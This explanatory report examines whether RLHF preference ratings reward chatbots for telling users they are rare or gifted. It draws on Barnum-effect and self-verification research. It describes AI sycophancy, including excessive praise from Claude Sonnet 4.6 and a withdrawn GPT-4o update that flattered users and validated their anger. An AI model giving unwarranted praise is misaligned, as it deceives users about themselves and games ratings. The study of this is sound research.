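# Do human preference ratings reward telling people they are exceptional?

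## What would it mean for ratings to reward claims that a user is exceptional?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which first learn to continue text from the internet. A model at that stage does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. Part of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers show people two answers to the same message, ask which is better, and use many such choices to change what the chatbot writes.

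An answer can win such a comparison for reasons other than quality, such as taking the reader's side, soothing them or telling them how perceptive they are. Researchers call it sycophancy when an answer agrees with, validates or praises a user more than the case warrants. Most of their studies concern agreement, fewer concern praise, and very few isolate the narrower message that the user is rare, gifted or unlike other people. Whether ratings favour that message depends on how training uses the ratings and on what counts as the message.

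### From two answers to a trained chatbot

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train the text-completing model on examples of good answers so that it responds to questions in the right form. Next they collect preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label showing which answer a rater chose. The rater may be the person who wrote the prompt (a user-rater) or someone else (a third-party rater). Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra output that gives any answer a single score. In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the chatbot in this step the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers.

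Choices turn into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If answer A has a score of 1.4 and answer B has a score of 1.0, the difference is 0.4. Then exp(−0.4) is about 0.67 and 1/1.67 is about 0.60, so the formula predicts that raters choose A 60 per cent of the time. Scores of 101.4 and 101.0 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training works backwards from raters' choices to scores. If raters choose A in 60 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.4 above B.

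In practice, developers usually repeat the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. Some skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the pairs, a method known as direct preference optimisation. Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several components of post-training.

### What counts as a uniqueness claim

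A uniqueness claim is a statement that the user, or the user's thought or work, is rare or superior compared with other people. It often appears alongside other pleasant statements, so it helps to separate them. Suppose someone writes: "I finally worked out why I put off my work. I'm not lazy, I'm avoiding the feeling of being bad at it. Does that make sense?" A chatbot could reply with any or all of the following sentences.

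| Kind of reply | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Agreement | "Yes, I think that explains it." |
| Emotional validation | "It's understandable that you'd want to get away from that feeling." |
| Ordinary praise | "You put that very clearly." |
| Uniqueness claim | "Very few people ever see this about themselves." |

Agreement concerns whether the user's explanation is right. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines emotional validation as language that reassures the user and offers empathy. Neither judges the user's merits, as praise does. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performances or products, and notes that a model can disagree while praising or agree without praising. The two behaviours also seem to be separate inside the models, according to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025).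 A uniqueness claim is usually a kind of praise too, but it differs from other praise in comparing the user with other people.

Telling users they are exceptional is close to what psychologists call social-comparison praise. In *The Effects of Social-Comparison Versus Mastery Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, Corpus, Ogle and Love-Geiger (2006) gave fourth- and fifth-grade children a high score on a set of puzzles, then praised some by comparing them with others, praised some for mastering the task, and gave the rest no praise. A review, *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002), says that relying heavily on social comparison can spoil otherwise sincere praise. But a claim that someone is unique need not rank them against others. For example, "Nobody else thinks the way you do" says that the listener is different and lets them decide whether that means better.

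The categories in chatbot research fit uniqueness claims less well. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) applied 28 codes to messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One code covers praise, encouragement and emotional validation together. Another covers claims that the user or their ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, but excludes ordinary statements of novelty. A third covers the chatbot's claims to have a special connection with the user that others lack, which concern the relationship rather than the user's merits. "Very few people ever see this about themselves" would probably fall under the broad praise code, along with "Great idea". Counts under these codes therefore only partly overlap with counts of uniqueness claims.

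Ordinary praise may also imply that someone is exceptional. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, found that when people see someone praised for a moral act, they infer that the act is less common and that others expect it less. The experiments concerned moral behaviour, not ideas or work, but if the inference carries over, "You put that very clearly" suggests that most people would not have. The definition above covers only explicit claims that a user is exceptional, so a test based on it measures what such a claim adds to whatever the praise implies.

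### Claims that are true

Some users are exceptional, so a rater who prefers an answer that says so may be rewarding accuracy. For example, if a user has found an error that went unnoticed for thirty years in a published proof, it is accurate to tell them "That is a rare thing to find."

Vennemeyer and colleagues propose a framework for praise in general, in which a contribution warrants more praise the further its quality exceeds what one could expect of that user. Both quality and expectation are scored from 0 to 1. A correct answer to a simple sum has quality 1. If, for illustration, one expects 0.2 of a five-year-old and 0.95 of an engineer, the child is 0.8 above expectation and the engineer 0.05, so "Great job" suits the child but sounds odd to the engineer.

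A uniqueness claim needs further justification, because it is also a claim about how many other people could do the same. The five-year-old deserves the "Great job" but not "No other child your age could have done that". In one of the same study's examples of excessive praise, a user with the persona of a therapist gave a shallow moral argument, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 called it an answer "that most people would not arrive at naturally". A chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of text, so it may have decent grounds for judging how common an idea is, but it has much weaker grounds for judging from one message how unusual a person is.

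### One pair of answers

To find out whether raters like the claim itself, one needs a minimal pair: two answers that differ, as far as possible, in one feature only. For the message about putting off work, the answer without the claim could read:

> Yes, that makes sense. Putting work off can be a way of avoiding a bad feeling. That is a useful thing to notice about yourself. It might help to start with ten minutes on the part you dread most.

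The answer with the claim is the same except for one word:

> Yes, that makes sense. Putting work off can be a way of avoiding a bad feeling. That is a rare thing to notice about yourself. You could start with ten minutes on the part you dread most.

Both answers agree with the user, compliment them, and give the same advice at the same length. The claim in the second is unwarranted because the user's explanation is common in self-help books. If one answer instead had an extra flattering sentence, a rater might choose it for its length or its praise rather than for the claim that the user is exceptional. In the sycophancy example in Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the plain answer states that exercise has health benefits. The altered one tells the user they are "absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful, so it adds agreement, praise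 and length all at once. Even with the one-word swap, some raters may see "rare" as a stronger compliment than "useful". Ruling that out would require a further version with strong praise but no comparison ("a brilliant thing to notice").

### What "systematically" requires

One rater who picks the "rare" answer proves nothing, and neither does a dataset in which winning answers happen to contain more uniqueness claims than losing ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain why for reward models. If the negative reviews in a dataset also have more typos, then a comparison of average scores for positive and negative reviews will partly measure typos, and it can show a large effect of sentiment on a model that ignores sentiment altogether. They ask instead for the average treatment effect:

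average effect = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

Ratings systematically reward claims that a user is exceptional if adding such a claim to an otherwise identical answer raises its reward on average across prompts. For human raters, the equivalent test is whether they choose the answer with the claim more than half the time, averaged over many raters and prompts.

The effect of the claim on ratings also has to be positive when the claim is unwarranted. Suppose raters choose the answer that says the user has done something rare 70 per cent of the time when this is true and 45 per cent of the time when it is false. These raters can tell the difference and mildly dislike the false version, but with equal numbers of each case the average is 57.5 per cent, which looks like a preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) address the same problem with agreement in *From Preference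 Data to Personalization* by labelling how valid each of the user's claims is before they count agreement as a failure.

### Four links

Ratings can train chatbots to call their users exceptional only if four conditions hold, and each needs its own test. Some candidate answers must say that the user is exceptional, raters must prefer those answers, reward models must learn that preference, and training must amplify it in the chatbot.

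If neither answer in a pair contains a uniqueness claim, the rater's choice carries no information about whether raters reward such claims. Conversely, the answers may contain many uniqueness claims because the model learned to make them from its example answers, even if raters are indifferent to them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because raters then favour their own beliefs. With uniqueness claims, there is a more direct reason to expect users and third-party raters to differ, since only the users are being complimented. Finding no preference for these claims among third-party raters would therefore be weak evidence that users rating their own conversations have none.

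A reward model may also fail to learn the preference that raters have. Shapira and colleagues show that raters can favour a feature in most comparisons while the learned reward, on average, goes against it. Suppose raters compare ten minimal pairs of answers to the same message. In nine pairs, 60 per cent of raters choose the answer with the claim, and in the tenth, where the claim comes across as mockery, only 1 per cent do. On average the claim wins 54 per cent of the time. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, each 60 per cent corresponds to a score gap of +0.4 and the 1 per cent to a gap of −4.6, so the mean gap is about −0.1. Reward models can also learn preferences that people do not have. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people and models the same pairs, covering length, formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, and the models' preferences went against the human majority in about four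 cases out of ten. And even if most of the validation in a dataset was deserved, a model may still learn simply that validation is rewarded, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn about agreement.

How far a learned preference then changes the chatbot depends on how hard training pushes towards high scores, written β, and on how likely each answer was before training. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × score) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the chatbot can give only the two answers about putting off work and starts with a 10 per cent chance of giving the "rare" one, which the reward model scores 0.4 higher. That chance rises to 14 per cent with β at 1, 45 per cent with β at 5, and 86 per cent with β at 10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general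 point that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in this way. The starting probability matters just as much. If it is one in ten thousand, training with β at 10 raises it only to about half a per cent.

Developers also combine several reward signals, and the balance between them can decide the outcome. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company withdrew within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. On this account, users' votes probably favoured agreeable answers, but the size of the shift depended on what else was changed or rewarded. OpenAI discussed sycophancy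 in general and did not single out claims that a user is exceptional.

A chatbot telling its users they are exceptional does not establish that human raters reward such claims. The chatbot may have learned to do this from human ratings, or from an AI judge (a language model that scores answers in place of a person) given written instructions to favor supportive answers. It may also be responding to a profile of the user that the developer placed before the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine both of these alternatives, alongside human preference data, and find that each can increase inappropriate agreement.

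## Why do people accept generic descriptions as true of themselves in particular?

A rater may choose an answer that calls them exceptional because they believe it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how readily people believe what a test or an expert supposedly reveals about their character, usually by giving everyone in a room the same description. A Barnum statement is a line in such a description that fits almost anyone but that readers accept as a personal insight. Most of these experiments use general descriptions, some flattering and some not. Few include claims that the reader is rare, so they provide only indirect evidence about how people respond to such claims.

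### Forer's classroom experiment

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a trick that Forer played on his introductory psychology class. He told the students about his questionnaire on hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and they asked to take it and receive a personality evaluation. All 39 filled it in. A week later, each student received a typed sketch with their own name on it, but every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a news-stand astrology book. The class had a quiz that day, so Forer could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion, and nobody saw a neighbour's copy.

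The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for a mean of about 4.3. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted about ten of the 13. Here are the results for six of the statements, two of them shortened.

| Statement | True | False | Uncertain |
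| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You have a tendency to be critical of yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You pride yourself as an independent thinker | 34 | 3 | 2 |
| You have a great need for other people to like and admire you | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| You have a great deal of unused capacity | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| Your sexual adjustment has presented problems for you | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

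The line about independent thinking comes closest to a claim that the student is unique, since it suggests that other people think less independently. But its literal meaning is only that the student takes pride in being independent, which could easily be true of all 34 who accepted it.

Forer argued that people differ in how much of a trait they have, and seldom in whether they have it. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" doesn't specify how much, so it is true of the reader without distinguishing them from anyone else. Readers who know their own self-criticism far better than other people's lack the comparison they would need to notice this.

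The students also rated the questionnaire itself, and Forer found no significant relation between these ratings and the number of statements each student accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, yet gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that people go wrong more easily when they judge a description as a whole than when they judge it line by line. A preference pair also records a judgement of a whole answer, so one pleasing sentence could plausibly lead a rater to prefer the whole answer.

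The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl named the phenomenon. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956), he complained that psychologists' reports were full of remarks that fit any psychiatric patient, such as that the patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others. His colleague Donald Paterson called such remarks personality description in the manner of P. T. Barnum, the circus owner. Meehl proposed the term "Barnum effect" for descriptions that seem to succeed "largely or wholly by virtue of their triviality".

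Forer had no comparison group, so his experiment cannot show whether the students approved of the sketch because it was general, because parts of it were flattering, or because it had their name on it. Later researchers varied these things one at a time.

### What makes people accept a description

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed several dozen of these studies. One of the more dependable findings is that people rate a description as more accurate if they think someone wrote it for them. In 1972 C. R. Snyder and Larson told one group of students that their personality interpretation was specifically for them, and another that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Several later experiments found the same. Two found no significant difference, although most of their results were in the same direction.

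In a horoscope experiment that Snyder published in 1974, everyone rated similar general statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Kaye (2007) reports in *Valuing the Irrational* that the average rating was 3.24 among people who believed the statements were generally true, 3.76 among those who believed the statements were based on their year and month of birth, and 4.38 among those who believed the exact day was used too. Chatbot users may not need to be told that an answer is personal, because it replies to something they have just written.

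People also rate general statements as more accurate than specific ones. French, Fowler and colleagues (1991), in *Belief in Astrology*, gave 52 people, most of them sixth-form students, three horoscopes each. A computer program generated one from the person's date of birth, another was a different participant's horoscope, and the third consisted of Forer's statements without the line about sexual adjustment. On a 1-to-5 accuracy scale, Forer's statements averaged 3.69, the person's own horoscope 3.08 and the other participant's 3.06.

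People accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit them and because they have nothing to compare the statements with. Few people would accept a statement that clearly doesn't fit, such as "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey". Dickson and Kelly reject the conclusion that people are gullible.

The status of the source matters less than one might expect. In the 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, students gave the same average rating, 4.6, whether they thought a graduate student or a clinical psychologist had interpreted their test, with 20 students in each group. Whether a computer or a person had supposedly scored the test also made no significant difference. In another study from the review, Ulrich and colleagues (1963) had inexperienced students deliver the description to friends, who rated it 4.05 on average, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment where a psychologist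 delivered it. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976) found in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations* that acceptance also did not depend on whether the description supposedly came from psychological testing, handwriting analysis or astrology.

A source's status seems to matter mainly when the description is negative. *Students' Sophistication Level and Confidence in Testing Procedures* (Rutledge, 1995) summarises an experiment by Halperin and colleagues (1976) in which people preferred positive descriptions to negative ones only when the source had low status. When the source had high status, they rated both as accurate. So an authoritative source may add little to a compliment, which people accept from almost anyone.

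The findings on raters' own traits are weaker. Dickson and Kelly report that people with a strong need for social approval accept favourable descriptions more readily and unfavourable ones less readily, with correlations of about 0.3 in one study. People who feel that outside forces control their lives also tend to accept general descriptions more, though not in every study. Most researchers found no difference between men and women. Trust in the method also seems to matter. Rutledge asked 35 students how much confidence they had in personality assessment, then gave them versions of Forer's sketch. The more confident half rated their version 86 per cent accurate on average, and the less confident half 72 per cent.

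### How much of this is flattery?

Dickson and Kelly conclude that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones. The first evidence, from Sundberg in 1955, was indirect. Favourable statements outnumbered unfavourable ones by five to one in the descriptions people accepted most and by two to one in those they accepted least. Later researchers varied favourability directly, and nearly all found the same preference. One apparent exception relied on judges' readings of students' comments, but two later studies, one of them by some of the same researchers, found the preference when they repeated the experiment with ordinary accuracy ratings.

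Another possible explanation for these results is that favourable statements are more often true. "You are usually considerate" is kinder than "You are usually cruel", but it also describes more people. When Snyder and Shenkel adjusted for how often each description was true of people in general in 1976, the difference between favourable and unfavourable descriptions was no longer significant. Rutledge also found no significant difference between Forer's sketch and a more flattering version, but with only 35 students and high ratings for both versions, that experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

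Other researchers give flattery a much larger role. *Does self-serving bias cancel the Barnum Effect?* (MacDonald and Standing, 2002) builds on earlier work, including a 1985 study by Johnson and colleagues, suggesting that people see themselves favourably whatever the evidence. MacDonald and Standing gave 27 people a personality test, then asked them to rate how well a list of positive, negative and neutral traits, supposedly revealed by the test, described them. The ratings favoured positive traits over negative ones, as a self-serving bias predicts. MacDonald and Standing concluded that this bias can cancel the usual Barnum effect, so that people no longer accept a test's supposed results when those results are unflattering.

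This is good evidence that acceptance has limits, but favourability probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because Forer's students also accepted many unflattering statements. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they were critical of themselves and 35 agreed that they were insecure inside.

A larger experiment also suggests that flattery is only part of the explanation. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, had Lithuanian students complete a 240-item personality questionnaire. A few weeks later, 243 of them received either their real results, the opposite of those results, an entirely positive description, or a description that put them at the average on every trait. On a 7-point scale for accuracy, the median rating was 6 for the real, positive and average descriptions, and 5 for the inverted one.

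Poškus also asked students to rate each statement separately. Students who had received the positive description mostly gave higher ratings to the statements that matched their actual scores, so some of their acceptance was rational. But students still rated the inverted description above the middle of the scale, even though Poškus had made it as different as possible from each student's results.

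People can thus accept a favourable statement both because it is pleasant and because it is true. A desire to think well of oneself (self-enhancement) would explain only the effect of pleasantness. Comparing a false compliment with an equally false criticism would help to separate the two effects, but few of these experiments did so.

### "True of me" and "truer of me than of others"

Someone can find a description accurate while knowing that it fits other people just as well. Forer suspected that people usually overlook this wider fit, but he did not ask his students about it.

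Ziv and Nevenhaus (1972) and Hampson and colleagues (1978), whose studies Dickson and Kelly describe, asked people to rate the same description twice, once for themselves and once for people in general. Participants rated it as truer of themselves. Two further studies found the same gap, though its size depended on how favourable the description was. Of the classic experiments, these come closest to showing that people read a general statement as distinctive of themselves.

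Greene (1977) objected that a high accuracy rating does not show that anyone feels unique, and asked students whether the interpretation described them as a unique person. They rated it as accurate but not unique to them, and recognised that it could apply equally well to their classmates. Harris and Greene (1984) compared three kinds of feedback. Students found Barnum feedback more accurate but less individual than both their real test results and the reverse of those results.

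Rutledge's results suggest the opposite. The 35 students' ratings of accuracy and uniqueness correlated at 0.76, so those who found the sketch accurate also tended to find it uniquely theirs. However, the question about uniqueness began by telling them that "an effort was made to create a profile that fit you", which may have encouraged the belief the question was meant to measure.

French and colleagues asked their 52 participants to rate each horoscope on a 4-point scale from "very general" to "very applicable to you personally". Forer's statements averaged close to 3, "quite applicable to you personally", while the other two horoscopes were nearer to 2, "quite general". So the participants rated the most general text as the most personal. But the scale treats "general" and "applicable to you" as opposites, so participants could not answer that a description was both.

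Dickson and Kelly suggest that people distinguish how accurate a description is from how unique it is to them when a researcher asks about each, but may not do so otherwise. That would reconcile most of these results. It also matters for chatbot training, because a rater who only picks the better of two answers isn't prompted to consider whether a compliment would fit everyone else too.

A harder test is to have people pick out their own profile. Greene, Harris and Macon (1979) gave students their real results from a personality inventory alongside the inverted results. Final-year and graduate students could reliably tell which was theirs, but 17 second-year students could not. In a second experiment, second-year students succeeded, and they did even better with the results of an aptitude test. People seem to know something about how they differ from others, and more about their abilities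 than their character. Seeing the alternative helps them, but a user reading a single compliment from a chatbot has nothing to compare it with.

### Claims that only a few people can satisfy

People who accept a classic Barnum statement such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" are usually right, even if they have learned nothing, because it is true of nearly everyone. But a uniqueness claim such as "Very few people think as clearly as you do" can be true of only a few, so if the speaker says it to everybody, those who accept it are usually wrong.

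Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 users, who are typical of the population, that they reason better than 95 per cent of people. This is true of 50 of them. Suppose it also gives them a Barnum statement that is true of 95 per cent of people, and that 800 users accept each message. At least 750 of those who accept the first message are mistaken, compared with at most 50 of those who accept the Barnum statement. Both messages satisfy the same number of users, so approval alone cannot reveal this difference, although showing each compliment to other users might.

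The chatbot might instead reserve the claim for users who seem exceptional. Meehl's paper contains a formula for when this works. If P is the share of people who have a trait and Q the share who lack it, a positive test result is more likely to be right than wrong only when

P / Q > (false positive rate) / (true positive rate)

Meehl's example was a test that detects 80 per cent of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others. A chatbot that identified exceptional users equally well would correctly praise 40 of the 50 exceptional people among the 1,000 users, but it would also praise about 143 of the other 950, so only 22 per cent of its claims would be true. To be right more often than wrong while still finding 80 per cent of the exceptional users, it would have to keep its false positive rate below about 4 per cent, which would be hard when judging from a few messages.

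So the Barnum experiments are not a full substitute for experiments on uniqueness claims. People accept general descriptions in large part because the descriptions are true, and a claim that someone is rare lacks that advantage. It may still gain acceptance by being pleasant and seeming to be about the reader in particular. Perhaps that is enough, since Poškus's students gave fairly high ratings to descriptions that contradicted their own test results.

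Early generic descriptions also compared people with others. A sketch that Paterson used in talks to luncheon clubs, later reprinted by Forer, begins by calling the listener "Above average in intelligence or mental alertness". Only about half of people can be above average in this sense, but many more are willing to think so. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94 per cent of college professors said they did above-average work. They explain that people overrate themselves on traits they can define for themselves, but not on traits with a clear standard, such as punctuality.

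This suggests that uniqueness claims will be easiest to believe when they are vague. If a chatbot says "You notice things that most people miss", a programmer may think of bugs and a parent of a child's moods. Both can find an example without having to consider how many other people could do the same. People have much less freedom to interpret "Your answer is better than 95 per cent of those submitted", because someone could check it.

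### Fictitious predictions from an AI

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, recruited 300 people online and analysed the results of 238. Participants answered questions about their zodiac sign and personality, then played a ten-round investment game with 10,000 virtual dollars. Each participant then read three predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly from astrology, a personality analysis and an AI model. The researchers had prepared all three in advance, and nothing participants did affected what they read.

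Half of the participants, chosen at random, received positive predictions. They read that they were likely to make rational decisions and had a good grasp of their emotions, and that their portfolio would have "higher-than-average performance in the long run". The other half read that they were impulsive and that their portfolio would do worse than average. Participants then rated each prediction on 7-point scales, including one for validity and one for how personalised it seemed.

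Averaged over all three sources, participants rated positive predictions higher than negative ones for validity (4.89 against 3.70) and personalisation (5.18 against 3.70). Lee also fitted a statistical model that took account of participants' traits, and estimated that positive AI predictions were rated 36 per cent higher than negative ones for validity (5.20 against 3.83) and 42 per cent higher for personalisation (5.50 against 3.88). Participants also found positive predictions more reliable and more useful, but these differences were smaller. They found the astrological predictions less valid than the AI ones overall, but good news raised the ratings by a similar amount whatever the source.

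The personalisation result is more interesting here because neither version contained anything personal. Being told something pleasant apparently made people feel that the prediction was about them. This does not show that people like to hear that they are exceptional. There was no neutral prediction, so it is hard to tell whether good news raised the ratings or bad news lowered them. The positive version also combined a compliment on the person's character, a comparison with other investors and the prospect of making money. A version that kept the compliment but dropped "higher-than-average" would have shown how much the comparison added.

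## Do people want praise, or confirmation of what they already believe?

Lee's participants may have preferred the positive predictions because praise is pleasant, or because most of them already thought of themselves as sensible people. The first explanation fits self-enhancement theory, according to which people want favourable views of themselves, whatever they currently think of themselves. The second fits self-verification theory, which the psychologist William Swann set out in 1983. According to this theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is negative. A stable self-view helps people predict how others will treat them, so evidence against it is unsettling.

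Self-enhancement theory and self-verification theory make the same prediction about people who think well of themselves, since praise both pleases them and confirms their view. Their predictions differ for people with negative self-views. If a chatbot tells someone who believes they write badly that they write beautifully, self-enhancement theory predicts that this person will like the compliment better than a reply confirming their belief, and self-verification theory predicts the opposite. The experiments comparing the theories concern praise and criticism of a person's traits, and do not separately test the effect of telling someone they are rare.

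### Feelings against judgements of accuracy

*The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (Swann, Griffin and colleagues, 1987) recruited 106 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a questionnaire about social confidence. Each student read aloud from a book while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. The experimenter then gave the student an evaluation, prepared in advance, that described them as either socially confident and at ease with strangers, or unsure and uncomfortable. The students then answered questions about the evaluation and their mood. Here are the average scores.

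| Measure | High self-view, praised | High self-view, criticised | Low self-view, praised | Low self-view, criticised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the evaluation (5 to 45) | 32.5 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| Mood (0 to 89, higher is better) | 67.1 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 52.0 |
| Liking for the evaluator (2 to 18) | 12.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

Students with low self-views thought the criticism was more accurate than the praise, but it still put them in a worse mood. Liking for the evaluator is probably the closest of these measures to a chatbot rating, because it reflects both how people feel about a message and whether they believe it. Both groups liked the flattering evaluator better, but the difference was smaller among students with low self-views (2.9 points) than among those with high ones (5.9 points).

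However, the low group averaged 46 on the confidence questionnaire, just below the midpoint of 48, so people who think worse of themselves might react differently.

The order of the questions also mattered. Among students who answered the mood questions first, those who received praise scored 14.7 points higher on mood than those who received criticism. Among students who first judged the evaluation's accuracy, the difference was only 5.0 points. The passage of time or judging accuracy may have dulled the feelings. The difference was smaller even among students with high self-views, who had no conflict between their feelings and their beliefs.

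In *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, Jussim, Yen and Aiello (1995) gave 172 people positive or negative feedback on an anagrams test and found broadly the same division. People's feelings depended mainly on how favourable the feedback was, while their judgements of its accuracy depended mainly on how well it fitted their self-views.

People's reactions to criticism may differ from the feelings they report, however. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency Over Flattery*, had students at Berkeley and Harvard give a speech in a mock job interview, with interviewers who either smiled and praised them or frowned and criticised them. Students reported feeling worse after criticism whatever their self-esteem. But among the criticised students, those with lower self-esteem had a smaller rise in blood pressure and, in the Berkeley group, less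 negative facial expressions. Criticism may be less stressful for people who expect it, even if they say it feels bad. A chatbot rating is a deliberate report, so it would probably miss this difference.

### Choosing an evaluator in a hurry

In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990), Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert asked what feedback people choose when they have little time or attention. Noticing that a comment is favourable takes almost no thought, but to tell whether it is wrong about you, you have to recall what you believe about yourself and compare the comment with it. People who are rushed or distracted would therefore be expected to choose praise.

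*The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar, 2020) describes research in which some participants were rushed into choosing an evaluator and others had to rehearse a phone number while choosing. Both groups chose favourable evaluators, even ones who thought more highly of them than they did of themselves, while participants who could think freely chose evaluators who saw them as they saw themselves.

This is stronger evidence for self-verification than the 1987 experiment, because people with low self-views passed over praise when they had time to think. But the samples were small, with 51 people in the third experiment.

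### Which motive is stronger?

Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, compared self-enhancement and self-verification with a third motive, the desire for accurate self-knowledge. Participants considered whether they had certain traits by choosing questions to ask themselves. The questions varied in how well they could reveal whether a person has a trait and in how likely they were to confirm it. Participants chose more revealing questions about positive traits central to their self-image than about central negative ones, and they more readily confirmed that they had the positive traits. Sedikides concluded that self-enhancement was the strongest of the three motives, followed by self-verification.

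In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy*, Kwang and Swann (2010) object that five of the six experiments did not measure what participants already thought of themselves, so they could not test self-verification. The other experiment, with 120 people, found correlations of almost equal size, 0.50 for self-enhancement and 0.46 for self-verification.

Kwang and Swann then reviewed the experiments that could test both theories and calculated two correlations for each experiment. The self-enhancement correlation measures how much people in general favour positive feedback over negative. The self-verification correlation measures how much more strongly people with high self-views favour it than people with low ones. The second can be positive even when everyone prefers praise, as with liking for the evaluator in the 1987 experiment. These are the averages after they removed studies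 they considered unsuitable.

| Outcome | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feelings after feedback | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Judgements about feedback, such as its accuracy or cause | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Choosing which feedback to see | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Rating how much one wants to see feedback | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Quality of a relationship, high risk of rejection | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Quality of a relationship, low risk of rejection | 0.05 | 0.19 |

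Kwang and Swann conclude that people want both praise and confirmation of what they already believe, and that the two motives govern different responses. Swann founded self-verification theory, so he was not a neutral judge, but he and Kwang do not favor his theory in their review.

Some of these differences are less certain than they appear in the review, because its significance tests treat each participant, rather than each study, as an independent result. Across all 19 studies in which people chose or rated feedback or evaluators, the average correlations were 0.22 and 0.25. The difference between the two varied across studies with a standard deviation of 0.25, so its standard error is about 0.25 / √19, or 0.06, which is twice the difference. By the same calculation, the advantage of self-enhancement in feelings is about three times its standard error, so that finding is much more certain.

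The contrast between choices and ratings may not apply to chatbots, even though a preference pair records a choice and a thumbs-up is closer to a rating. People in these experiments were deciding which feedback to see or whom to meet. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has already read both, and may choose the one that felt better to read.

Before this review, Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004) had reached a different conclusion in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation*, arguing that self-enhancement is more powerful than either self-verification or the desire for accuracy. Supporters of this view could also reply that feelings are the best guide to what people want, and feelings clearly favour praise. Kwang and Swann anticipate this reply but see no reason to give feelings priority over choices. They suggest that people may enjoy praise because it usually brings friends,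 jobs or respect. For chatbot training, though, the reason praise feels good hardly matters if the feeling affects people's ratings.

*Quantifying self-motives* (Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides, 2011), a more recent paper from the same side, used five samples to measure how strong each motive is in different people, rather than which motive is stronger overall. This approach suits chatbot ratings better because two raters could react to the same compliment in opposite ways.

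The risk of rejection may matter too. Kwang and Swann suggest that people with low self-views avoid critics who might abandon them, but tolerate criticism in a secure relationship. A chatbot is unlikely to abandon anyone, so users may have less reason to avoid its criticism. The preprint *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception* offers some support for this. In its first study, 58 Israeli students rated their own traits and later received false scores from questionnaires. They gave up 15.7 per cent of a possible bonus to retake questionnaires that had scored them about 30 points below their own rating, but only 5.8 per cent for those that had scored them about 30 points above it. But people may want to retake a test because they think its result is wrong, so this doesn't show that they would upvote a critical chatbot.

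### Why the theories usually agree about the average person

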